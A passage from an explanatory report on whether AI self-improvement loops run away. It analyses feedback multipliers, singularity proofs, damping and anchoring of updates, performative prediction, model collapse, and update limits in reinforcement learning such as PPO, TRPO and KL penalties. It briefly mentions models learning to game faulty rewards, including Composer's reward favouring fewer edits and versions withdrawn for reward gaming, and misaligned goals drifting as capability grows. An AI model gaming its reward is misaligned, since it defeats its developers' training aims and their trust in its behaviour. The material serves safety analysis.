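| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These dates depend on Burtsev's assumptions and are not forecasts. Burtsev set the research speed so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with surveys of experts, and chose where on the scale to put AGI and superintelligence. No measurements yet constrain a, the rise of χ or the shape of σ.

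The comparisons between rows are more useful than the dates. In the weak scenario, R barely exceeds 1, and only for a time, yet the step from AGI to superintelligence shrinks from 72 years to 12. Even in the smooth scenario, where R never comes near 1, superintelligence arrives 22 years early. Keeping R below 1 would prevent runaway growth, but progress might still be too fast for people to manage. Slowing research could do more to control the pace. If the model had no delay, cutting the research speed to a tenth would make every interval in the table ten times as long, though R would rise and fall at the same levels of capability.

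Measuring R for each laboratory separately may also miss runaway growth. Suppose each of two laboratories has an R of 0.7 from its own improvements and gets another 0.4 from the other's. Alone, each is below the threshold of 1, but a gain they share grows by a factor of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. In Burtsev's scenarios with several competitors, the shortest step from AGI to superintelligence, 2.8 years, occurs in an open ecosystem where every laboratory's own R is below 1.

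### Can capability become infinite in finite time?

The most extreme version of runaway growth is a singularity in the mathematical sense, where capability passes every finite level before a certain date. It appears in models where growth is more than proportional to capability. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove that if capability I always grows at a rate of at least cI^p, with p above 1, it becomes infinite no later than

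I₀^(1 − p) / [c(p − 1)]

where I₀ is the starting level. With p = 2, I₀ = 1 and c = 1 per year, the deadline is one year away. Constant damping with α = 0.1 lowers c to 0.1 and moves the deadline to ten years.

Damping that strengthens as capability grows can keep capability from ever becoming infinite. Jafari and colleagues show that this holds if a policy keeps capability's growth rate at or below a fixed multiple of its current level. With p = 2, the developer would have to apply a tenth of each proposed change once capability had grown tenfold, and a hundredth once it had grown a hundredfold. They suggest controlling growth through power caps, limits on computing jobs and mandatory evaluations. Growth in proportion to capability is still exponential, however, so the guarantee rules out infinite capability but little else. It also requires a measure of capability that a developer can trust,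 and benchmarks may not be reliable enough to provide one.

Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) questions whether such singularities are likely. The equations assume that capability feeds back continuously, but building a successor takes time. If every cycle takes at least a week, only finitely many cycles fit into a year, and since each adds a finite amount, capability stays finite. Growth that would reach infinity in finite time in the continuous model becomes a double exponential, which is still extremely fast.

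Capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the cycles shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into that time. Cycles of 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on add up to two years, so even a gain of one point per cycle produces a singularity. If the cycles last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their sum has no limit, and no gain per cycle is large enough to produce one. Applying only a tenth of every gain therefore wouldn't postpone the singularity if the cycle times halved on a fixed schedule. Damping would postpone it only if the cycles became faster because capability had grown.

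By Ord's theorem, a minimum update interval stops runaway self-improvement, which constant damping can't do. Ord expects some minimum to exist in practice anyway. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but gains from that alone would soon run out, and better chips or a new round of pretraining take months or years. On this view, growth would most likely accelerate while cycles get shorter, then continue at a high exponential rate, and finally level off.

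Ord doesn't conclude that self-improvement is safe. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. That speed alone could be dangerous. Ordinary damping would help in this case, because the aim is to reduce a high speed, not to escape an unstable equilibrium.

### The case that self-improvement loses too much to run away

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, doubts that the self-improvement loop will amplify itself at all. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), Lambert expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect, because friction wastes much of the gain from each cycle.

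Part of this friction comes from the kind of research AI can automate. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a leading model has to do well on many things at once, and a lower error doesn't reliably make it more useful. Lambert remembers the excitement about AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate model design that never changed researchers' daily work.

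More agents also bring diminishing returns. A researcher can direct three or four agents on separate parts of a problem, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. Lambert appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, which says that the part of a job that workers can't share limits the speed-up. If a tenth of the work must happen in sequence, the whole job can't go more than ten times as fast, however many agents work on it. The smallest of the three frictions is that people decide which projects get scarce computing power. Lambert expects that to continue however good the models become.

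In Burtsev's terms, the argument is that χ is low and that a soon stops rising. Trammell's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) treats the point about many agents more formally. Only so many researchers can work usefully in parallel at any moment, but better tools can raise that limit. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, an explosion goes ahead as in the standard models. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion is slower. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell suggests giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of agents to see when extra agents stop helping.

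Later evidence has weakened Lambert's case without refuting it. By August 2026 Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research, so the automatable part of research was broader than it looked in March. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled, mostly because of AI, also fits badly with a linear trend. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that this doubling understates AI's effect. AI speeds up research work but doesn't itself supply more chips or data, and research has diminishing returns, so the work must have become far more than twice as fast. This is a good argument, but it also supports Lambert, because if research work speeds up fivefold, say, and progress only doubles, most of the speedup has not turned into progress.

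Two researchers at METR (2026), summarising a paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement, considered several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. So a developer can't assume that friction will keep the multiplier below 1.

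### Slower does not mean better aligned

A safety measure should keep an AI's goals in place while its capability grows, but damping slows changes in both. Suppose that in each cycle an AI's capability grows by 20% and the deviation of its goals from what people approved grows by 10%. Without damping, a tenfold gain in capability takes 12.6 cycles, and the deviation grows by a factor of 1.1^12.6, or about 3.3. If damping cuts each update to a tenth of its size (α = 0.1), capability grows by 2% per cycle and the deviation by 1%. The same tenfold gain then takes 116 cycles, and the deviation grows by a factor of 1.01^116, or about 3.2.

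With damping, the developer's system improves more slowly but is almost exactly as misaligned at any given level of capability. Stronger damping doesn't help much, since a tenfold gain in capability would still multiply the deviation by at least the square root of 10, about 3.16. If the deviation grew by 20% a cycle and capability by 10%, damping would make the misalignment slightly worse, because a tenfold gain would multiply the deviation by 98 with damping and by 82 without it.

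These figures assume that damping reduces both kinds of growth in the same proportion. That is reasonable if training pushes steadily towards the wrong goal, as it did when Composer's reward favoured fewer edits, but not if the deviation comes from overshooting, where damping can do more to preserve alignment. If the damage from an update grows with the square of its size, an update a tenth as large does a hundredth of the damage. The deviation then grows by 0.1% a cycle, and by only about 12% over the whole tenfold gain.

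Even when the push is steady, damping gives reviewers more chances to correct the deviation. If they find and remove 5% of it after every update in the first example, it still grows by a factor of about 1.7 without damping by the time capability has grown tenfold. With α = 0.1, each correction is larger than the 1% that the update adds, and less than 1% of the original deviation remains at the same level of capability. The benefit comes entirely from doing 116 reviews instead of 13, and it would vanish if reviewers let ten small updates pass before each check. The example also rests on the optimistic assumption that reviewers can find 5% of the deviation however small it becomes.

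### Anchoring to a fixed version

A damped update starts from the latest version, so it carries along whatever deviation has already built up. Anchoring pulls every update back towards one fixed reference x₀, such as the original model. With an anchor of strength w, between 0 and 1, the rule is

new x = w·x₀ + (1 − w)T(x)

The reference stays the same, so a change in the current version affects the next one only through T. The multiplier is therefore (1 − w)λ. With λ = 1.5, any w above 1/3 brings the multiplier below 1, which no damping factor could do.

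Let x be a system's distance from the original model, so x₀ = 0, and suppose each update without an anchor takes x to T(x) = 1.5x + 1. Successive versions are then at 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.1, and the steps keep growing. With an anchor weight of w = 0.4, the rule becomes new x = 0.9x + 0.6, which settles at 6. With w = 0.5, x settles at 2. At exactly w = 1/3, x grows by two thirds with each update and never settles.

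Anchoring also limits how far the system can move. It creates a new fixed point near the reference, and a system held there has stopped improving as well as drifting. Wu, Wang and colleagues compared two versions of their training experiment, one in which the model always learned from the original model's solutions and one in which it learned from the current model's. On problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model with the fixed source reached 74.4% after ten revisions, against 83.3% with the current source. On a harder competition, the fixed source gave 47.7% and the current source 51.5%. Even the version with the current source was partly anchored, because its teacher was always a frozen copy of the original model.

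A developer who wants further progress can move the anchor, but growth then resumes. In the example with w = 0.4, the system first settles at 6. If the developer approves that version as the new anchor, the system settles at 30, and after another approval it settles at 126. Moving the anchor after every update turns the rule into wx + (1 − w)T(x), which is damping with α = 1 − w. Anchoring therefore stops runaway growth only while the developer leaves the anchor in place. It does give the developer a definite decision about whether to move it, and the system stays at rest until they do.

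Original human-written data, mixed into every round of training, can serve as the reference in place of a model. The anchor can also be limited to part of the system. If goal deviation grows by 10% a cycle, anchoring only the goals would contain it with w just above 1/11, and capability could continue to grow. Applying the averaging formula to a language model's weights can't restrain goals alone, because the same weights determine both what the model can do and what it tends to do.

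## Do smaller updates stabilise a model that shapes its own training data?

Smaller updates help when a model's influence on its data makes it overshoot, but not when that influence reinforces the model's errors. If the model learns only from its own outputs, smaller updates delay its decline but don't prevent it.

When a bank charges more to applicants whom its model rates as risky, the higher rate makes some of them default, and others change how they use credit to get a better score. The bank then trains its next model on behaviour that the last one helped to produce. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call such predictions performative and give a mathematical framework for them in *Performative Prediction*.

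Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that people produce once the bank uses that model. Each round of full retraining finds the model with the lowest average error on D(θ), puts it into use and collects new data. The update map T takes θ to that lowest-error model. A model is stable if it already has the lowest average error on the data that results from its use, which makes it a fixed point of T.

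Perdomo and colleagues prove that full retraining converges to a single stable model if

sensitivity × smoothness ÷ curvature < 1

Sensitivity is how much the data change per unit of change in the model. Smoothness is how much the slope of the error changes when the data change. Curvature is how sharply the error rises on either side of the best model, so when curvature is high, a change in the data moves the best model less. The left-hand side of the condition is an upper limit on L, the number that must be below 1 for T to be a contraction. If a model predicts a single number and its error is half the squared difference from the outcome, smoothness and curvature are both 1. The condition then requires outcomes to change by less than the prediction does.

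They also show that convergence can fail if any of the assumptions is dropped. For instance, if the error is a linear function of the model's parameter, retraining can move that parameter back and forth between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly people respond to the model's predictions.

In a simulation with data on 18,357 real borrowers, Perdomo and colleagues let applicants adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Fully retraining the model each round led it to converge within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly, but it failed to converge when they responded strongly. Taking one small training step per round produced the same pattern more slowly. They used only one rule for the step size, so the experiment doesn't show whether even smaller steps would have led to convergence when responses were strong. Their convergence theorem didn't cover any of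 the small-step runs, yet those with weak responses converged, so its condition is stricter than necessary.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

The condition measures how strongly people respond but ignores the direction, and whether damping works depends on the direction. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a model that makes this easy to see. A video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the ones with high predictions prominently. Measured relative to the average video,

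watch time = s × quality + λ × predicted watch time

where s is the weight of quality. Retraining replaces each prediction with the watch time it led to, so the strength of the feedback, λ, is also the multiplier.

Video recommendations are self-fulfilling, so λ is positive. Traffic forecasts are often self-defeating because drivers crowd onto the road the forecast recommends, which makes λ negative. Strong enough damping can therefore stabilise traffic forecasts, but not recommendations with a λ of 1 or more.

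Hardt's remedy for strong positive feedback is regularisation, a penalty on large predictions. With a penalty of strength δ, retraining divides every new prediction by 1 + δ, so the multiplier becomes λ/(1 + δ). This is anchoring with zero as the fixed reference. If s is 0.1, λ is 1.5 and δ is 1, the multiplier falls to 0.75 and the predictions settle at 0.2 times quality. They are on the wrong scale but rank the videos correctly.

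Without the penalty, the same example has a stable model that predicts −0.2 times quality. It therefore ranks the worst videos first, and the way it displays videos makes its predictions come true. Ordinary retraining moves away from this model. But Hardt also shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate λ and jump to the unpenalised stable model, much as Aitken's rule does. When λ is above 1, that jump leads to the model with the reversed ranking.

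When λ is below 1, retraining converges without damping. In Hardt's example, clicks on a platform depend 90% on the display ranking and 10% on quality. Here s = 0.1 and λ = 0.9, so the predictions converge to quality, and damping would only slow them down.

### A forecast with no stable version

For some responses to a model's predictions, retraining has no stable point to converge to. Perdomo and colleagues give an example that one can read as a traffic forecast. A navigation service publishes θ, its estimate of the chance of a jam on a certain road. If θ is above 1/2, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear, which counts as 0. If θ is 1/2 or less, they all take it and it jams, which counts as 1. The service retrains by minimising the squared error on the latest data, so it predicts whatever happened last time, and its forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever. No forecast is stable,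 because each one causes an outcome for which a different forecast would have lower error.

With a damping factor of 0.1, the rule becomes

new θ = 0.9θ + 0.1 × outcome

A forecast that starts at 0 climbs past 1/2 on the seventh update. It then stays between 0.45 and 0.55, because the lowest it can fall is to just above 0.45, from just above 0.5, and the highest it can rise is to 0.55, from 0.5. It eventually alternates between about 0.474 and 0.526. A damping factor of 0.01 would narrow the band to between 0.495 and 0.505, but no damping factor would make the forecast settle on a single value.

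Damping still makes the forecast much more accurate. The squared error is 1 in every round without it and about 0.277 with it, close to the best possible value of 0.25. But the road still switches between empty and jammed with every update, and anyone who monitored only the forecast would miss that.

Such sudden responses are common wherever people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin schools, which provide extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. Graduation rates jump at that threshold, and a tiny change in the model can move a student across it, so the sensitivity has no upper limit and the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

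### Updating less often, or on older data

A developer can also change how often they release a model. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, compares two schedules. In greedy deployment, the developer releases the model after every small training step. In lazy deployment, the developer takes many steps on data from one version before releasing the next, and the number of steps grows with each release.

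Suppose the number of steps the lazy developer takes between releases is proportional to the square of the release number. To cut the expected squared distance from the stable model to a hundredth, the greedy developer then needs about 100 times as many releases and 100 times as much data, while the lazy developer needs about 10 times as many releases and 1,000 times as much data. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey, also called *Performative Prediction*, greedy deployment works particularly well when the model has little influence on its data, and lazy deployment converges faster when it has more.

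Both guarantees require the same condition as full retraining, so neither schedule is proven to stabilise the model in any additional cases. Lazy deployment gives people fewer versions to check, though each can differ more from the last.

The world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), by Lee and Zrnic, studies both schedules when only part of the data responds to the model. Their error bounds include a term that sums how far the stable model moves each round. Greedy deployment is guaranteed to track the stable model only if that movement shrinks quickly enough.

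Another option is to train on data from several past versions of the model. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that averaging the last two datasets raises the limit for convergence from 1 to about 1.155 in their version of the framework, which measures people's response differently. In a credit-scoring simulation, using two datasets instead of one nearly halved the change in error that the population's reaction caused. Longer histories helped further, but with diminishing returns.

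In the simple case with one multiplier, λ, averaging the last two datasets works much like damping. With λ = −1.5, plain retraining diverges, but averaging makes the deviation shrink by about 13% a round. With λ = 1.1, the deviation still grows, by about 7% a round instead of 10%. This appears to conflict with a guarantee for every response up to 1.155, so a developer shouldn't count on the extra margin between 1 and 1.155 when predictions are self-fulfilling.

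Khorsandi and colleagues also analysed a form of damping that penalises moving away from the current version of the model. Their guarantee for it is no better than the one for plain retraining. This makes sense because a guarantee has to cover self-fulfilling responses as well as self-defeating ones, and damping only slows down the self-fulfilling ones.

### A random mixture of past versions

Even a cleverer damping schedule probably can't efficiently find a stable model whenever one exists. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard once sensitivity × smoothness ÷ curvature is above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, and nobody knows a fast general method for its hardest members.

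Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by keeping every version of the model that a learning method has produced and picking one at random for each prediction. If the method has "no regret", this mixture becomes stable however people respond.

Regret is a learner's total error minus the total error the best fixed model would have made on the same data. In the traffic example, full retraining has a squared error of 1 per round. A constant forecast of 1/2 would have had an error of 0.25 on the same outcomes, so the regret stays at 0.75 per round. Constant damping with α = 0.1 lowers it to about 0.027 per round, where it levels off. A no-regret method is one whose regret per round approaches zero.

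Retraining on all past data instead of only the latest achieves this in the traffic example. If the first forecast is 1, the later ones are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. Each later forecast is the average of all past outcomes, so every new outcome counts for less than the one before. This is equivalent to damping with a factor of 1, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

The proof for the general case is short. The mixture's average error is the average of the errors each version made on the data it brought about. Any rival model's average error on those same data is its score in hindsight. The difference between the two averages is the regret per round, apart from sampling noise, which averages out to zero. The argument holds however people respond, even if they react suddenly or perversely, and Farina and Perdomo extend it to people who react to the whole history of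 past models.

Ordinary gradient descent, which moves a model a small step in the direction that reduces its error, is a no-regret method if the error is convex (bowl-shaped) and the steps shrink in proportion to 1/√t, where t counts the rounds. After T versions, no fixed model could beat the mixture by more than

1.5 × G × D / √T

on average, where G is the steepest slope of the error and D is the width of the permitted range of parameters. A hundred times as many versions therefore cut the possible shortfall to a tenth.

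The error of a large neural network isn't convex, so this guarantee doesn't apply to systems such as Composer. The mixture would also be awkward as a safety measure because it keeps old versions in use, including any that staff withdrew for learning to game their reward. Dropping those versions would be sensible, but the proof covers only the full mixture.

### A stable model can be a bad one

Stability means only that a developer who retrains on the latest data gets the same model back. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model brings about never contradict it.

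Suppose a bank's forecasts for one group of borrowers are self-fulfilling. If it forecasts that 5% will default, it charges low interest and 5% do. If it forecasts 40%, it charges so much interest that 40% do. A forecast of 15% would also come true, but it is a tipping point. Forecasts between 15% and 40% lead to more defaults than forecast, and those between 5% and 15% lead to fewer. A bank that starts with a forecast of 20% therefore ends up at 40%, whether or not it damps its updates. Almost everyone would be better off at 5%, but the default rate will keep matching the bank's forecast of 40%.

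Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain why it is hard to detect when a stable model is not the best one overall. A developer can check that a model is stable using only the data that it brings about. Checking that it is the best would require knowing how people would respond to every alternative, and the only sure way to find out is to try them.

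A stable model is close to the best one when people respond weakly to it and the error has strong curvature. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between the two models is then at most a fixed multiple of sensitivity divided by curvature. There is no such guarantee when people respond strongly. Farina and Perdomo cite two papers with worst-case examples in which the stable solution has the highest possible error. Damping can therefore make a system settle on a model that nobody would choose, and its stability may make people less inclined to look for a better one.

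### Models trained on their own outputs

A generative model can shape its own training data if its developer trains the next version on text or images the model produced, even if the model doesn't change anyone's behaviour. The usual fear is model collapse, in which each version produces less varied outputs than the one before, until the outputs are nearly all alike.

In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) prove that a very simple model, a bell curve, loses its spread when each new curve is fitted to a sample from the previous one. A sample's spread is on average slightly smaller than that of the curve it came from, and these losses compound over generations. With one variable, the expected spread halves in about 25 generations if each sample has ten points, and in about 275 if it has a hundred.

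Damping delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it, because it doesn't remove the cause. With unlimited samples, the new curve would be identical to the old one, so every curve is a fixed point and the multiplier is exactly 1, with or without damping. Nothing pulls the model back after a chance error, so the errors accumulate. A damping factor of 0.1 makes each chance error a tenth as large, so the collapse takes about a hundred times as long.

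Bertrand and colleagues then study what happens if every round of training also includes the original real data. Let r be the number of generated examples per real one. They prove that retraining is stable near the best attainable model if

r(1 + Lε/c) < 1/2

Here ε is the distance between the best attainable model and the real data, c is the curvature of the training objective at that model, and L measures how much the curvature depends on the data. If the model can match the real data perfectly, ε is zero and the condition becomes r < 1/2, so generated examples may make up at most a third of the training set. A less capable model needs a larger share of real data. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and it assumes that samples are unlimited and that training starts close to the best model. With limited samples, the proof guarantees only that the model is likely to stay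 close to the best one.

The researchers tested the idea on 50,000 small pictures of objects and animals and on 70,000 pictures of faces. After each round, the model generated as many images as there were real ones, and they added some or all of these to the full real set and continued training. Models trained only on their own images got steadily worse in every experiment. A strong image generator called EDM stayed stable on the small pictures even with as many generated images as real ones, but on the faces it stayed stable only when there were fewer than half as many generated images as real ones.

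As retraining went on, EDM's images became less realistic but covered more of the range of real images, while images from another type of model became more realistic. A developer who watched only for shrinking variety could miss EDM's loss of realism.

### Why real data acts as an anchor

The original images pull every new version towards the same place, however far the latest one has strayed. Hardt works this out for language models, assuming unlimited data and a perfect fit. If a share w of each training set is real, the new model is

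w × real distribution + (1 − w) × current model

Under the anchoring rule, a fraction w of the training text comes from real writers, and each round multiplies the model's deviation from their usage by 1 − w. Suppose real writers use a certain word 2% of the time in some context, and the model uses it 4% of the time. If a tenth of the training text is real, the next version uses the word 3.8% of the time and the one after that 3.62%, with the excess falling by a tenth each round.

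The formula is easy to confuse with damping, because damping with α = 0.1 also mixes one tenth of a proposed replacement with nine tenths of the current model. But mixing corrects the model only if part of the mix comes from an outside source. If the developer trains the replacement only on the model's own text, the replacement also uses the word 4% of the time, and so does any blend of the two.

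Damping can slow the correction that real text provides. If a developer trains on data that is one-tenth real text and then applies only a tenth of the resulting change, an existing error shrinks by 1% a round instead of 10%. But damping also reduces the effect of chance errors. If these are about the same size in every round, this much damping cuts the typical long-run error they cause to about a third of what it would otherwise be. The choice depends on whether the developer worries more about chance errors or an existing one.

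In Hardt's analysis, any fixed share of real data, however small, is enough to eventually remove the whole error. This condition is less strict than that of Bertrand and colleagues, mainly because Hardt assumes a model that can fit anything. The share can even shrink over time, as long as the shares from all rounds add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would meet this condition, but shares that halve every round would not, and part of the error would remain permanently.

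### Replacing old data or keeping it

A developer training a model on its own output can replace the generated data each round or add it to a growing pool. Hardt credits Gerstgrasser and colleagues with showing in 2024 that accumulating data can stabilise this kind of training. But Hardt's results show that it also makes recovery from an existing error much slower, because the pool still contains the output of every earlier, worse version of the model.

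If each round adds one real example for every nine generated ones to a pool that keeps all earlier data, the error eventually shrinks in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds. Halving the error then takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. If each round uses the same mixture but discards the old data, the error halves in less than seven rounds. If the pool keeps its old data but each round adds equal amounts of real and generated data, halving the error takes only four times as many rounds as have already passed.

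Keeping old data is much better at limiting chance errors. This is easy to calculate for a model that only estimates an average. The first version learns from a sample of real data. In each round, the model then generates a new sample of the same size, with no new real data. The table gives the expected squared error, with the first version's set to 1.

| Training rule | After 10 rounds | After 100 | After 1,000 |
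|---|---|---|---|
| Latest outputs only | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |
| Latest outputs only, α = 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |
| All real and generated data so far | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Original real data plus an equal amount of latest outputs | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Constant damping looks best after ten rounds, but its error keeps growing. Training on a growing pool of samples stops the error from increasing because each new sample is a smaller part of the total, so the effective damping factor falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Using the original real data works slightly better still, without shrinking the updates.

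The difference between a growing pool of data and a fixed anchor of real data is larger when the errors aren't random. Suppose a model slightly favours what it already does most, so it exaggerates some habit by one unit each time it learns from its own outputs. After 100 rounds, a model that trains only on its latest outputs has moved 100 units, or 10 with a damping factor of 0.1. A model that trains on a growing pool has moved about 4.2 units, and after 1,000 rounds about 6.5, so its drift slows but has no limit. A model that trains on the original real data and an equal amount of new output never moves more than one unit.

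An anchor of this kind must consist of real data, which is becoming difficult to ensure. Bertrand and colleagues note that large web datasets already contain generated images and that these are hard to detect. If a developer believes that people wrote 10% of the training text, but the current model wrote half of that 10%, the true share is 5% and errors fade only half as fast as expected. Data collected before generative models became common avoid this problem, but they don't cover anything that has happened since.

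## How do current training methods limit the size of an update, and what does that prevent?

Most reinforcement learning methods already damp their updates, mainly to keep training from collapsing. If the reward is wrong, damping delays the wrong behaviour but doesn't stop the model from learning it.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. After trying out a policy, a learner can estimate which actions would have done better and switch to a new policy that always takes them. But those estimates come from situations the old policy reached, and they assume the old policy will choose every later action. For example, suppose users like it when Composer, Cursor's coding model, starts a task with a large edit and then tests it carefully. A new version that makes large edits at every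 step may reach situations that Cursor has no data on.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by mixing the two policies:

new policy = (1 − α) × old policy + α × proposed policy

Conservative policy iteration applies the damping rule to probabilities. At each step, the system takes an action from the proposed policy with probability α, and otherwise acts as before.

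Let A be the average advantage of the proposed actions, meaning how much better they do than the old policy's own actions when taken in situations the old policy reaches and followed by the old policy. If A is positive, a single new action helps on average. Harm occurs when one new action leads somewhere the old policy wouldn't have gone and a second is a bad choice there. The gain is therefore proportional to α, but for small α the possible loss is proportional to α². Halving α halves the gain and quarters the possible loss, so the gain is larger than the loss if α is small enough.

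To make this exact, Kakade and Langford use the chance that the system has already taken a new action before step t, which is 1 − (1 − α)^t. Adding up the gains and possible losses over all steps gives

improvement ≥ α/(1 − γ) × [A − 2αγh/(1 − γ(1 − α))]

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and h is the largest average gain or loss from the proposed actions in any one situation. If rewards lie between 0 and R, setting α = (1 − γ)A/(4R) guarantees an improvement of at least A²/(8R). With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and A = 0.1, α is 0.0025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125, so this guarantee requires very small steps.

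The guarantee is also hard to carry over to neural networks. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that no existing version of the algorithm keeps its step-by-step guarantee when it uses an approximation instead of a complete table of situations. Even in the original setting, the guarantee covers only the reward the learner receives, which may not match what people want.

### Trust regions and clipping

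Mixing policies is awkward for large models because a true mixture has to keep every past network. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), or TRPO, instead trains a single network and limits the KL divergence between its old and new policies to a small number δ. The trust region is the set of policies within this limit.

The reasoning is much the same as for mixing. A learner can use the old policy's data to estimate how well a new policy would do. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this estimate has the right value and slope at the old policy, so it is reliable for nearby policies but may be badly wrong for more distant ones. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves that one trust-region update can make a policy worse by at most an amount that depends on δ.

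A limit on divergence also limits how much probabilities can change. By Pinsker's inequality, no event's probability can change by more than the square root of half the divergence, so a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most ten percentage points, the size of the shift from 50/50 to 60/40 in the earlier example. In theory, TRPO requires a limit on divergence in every situation, but in practice it limits only the average. An average of 0.01 would permit a divergence of 10 in one situation out of a thousand if the others did not change.

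*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, which replaces the explicit limit with clipping, a rule that takes less computation. PPO divides the new probability of each action by the old one and stops rewarding changes that take this ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising a good token's probability from 50% to more than 60% brings no further gain in the training objective. According to *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), keeping every ratio inside the range would limit the divergence to about ε²/2, or 0.02 for ε = 0.2.

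Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability ratio further outside the range, but it doesn't pull the ratio back. Because all tokens share the same weights, training on one can still push another outside. *QUATRO* (2026) points out that clipping no longer controls a token once this has happened. Limiting the ratio also allows rare tokens a smaller absolute change than common ones. With ε = 0.2, a token at 0.1% may rise only to 0.12%, while one at 80% may rise to 96%.

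Two other common techniques apply the damping formula directly to weights. One is the target network. Some methods train a network to predict future rewards partly from its own predictions, so its errors can compound. A target network is a slowly updated copy that supplies those predictions instead. After each training step, its weights move a small share of the way towards those of the trained network, often about half a percent. At that rate, it takes about 138 steps to cover half of a sudden change.

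Weight averaging keeps a running average of a model's weights during training, and developers may release the averaged model instead of the latest version. This damps the self-update loop only if the averaged model also produces the data for the next round. Otherwise training continues undamped, and averaging only smooths the changes users see.

### Distance from the last version or from the first

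TRPO and PPO damp updates by limiting how far each version of the model moves from the previous one. Developers often also anchor the model to a fixed earlier version, especially in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The anchor is commonly a penalty on the KL divergence from the model as it was before RLHF.

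Both kinds of limit can use the same formula. Suppose each round of training maximises

reward − k × KL divergence from a reference model

where k is the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/k), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, the reward for the first is higher by 1, and k is 10. After one round, the model gives the first answer 52.5% of the time.

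If the reference is the original model, the model gives the first answer 52.5% of the time after every round, but if the reference is the latest version, the odds of that answer grow by a factor of 1.105 per round. The model then gives it 73% of the time after ten rounds and 99.3% after 50. As long as the reward stays the same, n rounds with a penalty of k relative to the latest version produce exactly the same model as one round with a penalty of k/n relative to the original, so a damped model behaves like an anchored model whose anchor weakens with each round.

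Since divergence grows with the square of the shift, the total also depends on whether the updates push in the same direction. If 100 updates each have a divergence of 0.0002 and all push the same way, the last version has a divergence of about 2 from the first, compared with about 0.02 if their directions are random. A persistent push, such as a faulty reward, therefore moves a model much further than random noise under the same limit.

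### Clipping compared with an exact limit

Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, tested replacing clipping with an exact KL limit. For each token, their method compares the probabilities proposed by training with those of the previous version. If the divergence exceeds the limit, the method moves the proposed probabilities back to the nearest distribution that satisfies it; otherwise, it leaves them unchanged.

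That nearest distribution is a weighted average of the old and proposed log-probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. This is damping with a separate α for each token. For example, if the old version split 50/50 between two tokens, the proposal were 90/10 and the limit were 0.02, the method would allow about 60/40, which moves the log-odds about 18% of the way to the proposal. The extra computation is modest because the limit affects very few tokens, and usually only five to ten candidates at each position have enough probability to matter.

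The table compares success rates on held-out mathematics problems for the open model Qwen3-8B. The five training methods differ mainly in how they determine whether an answer was better than expected.

| Training method | With clipping (%) | With TROLL's KL limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0 | 69.1 |
| Dr.GRPO | 65.3 | 67.4 |
| PPO | 60.2 | 71.5 |
| GSPO | 0.0 | 70.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6 | 72.8 |

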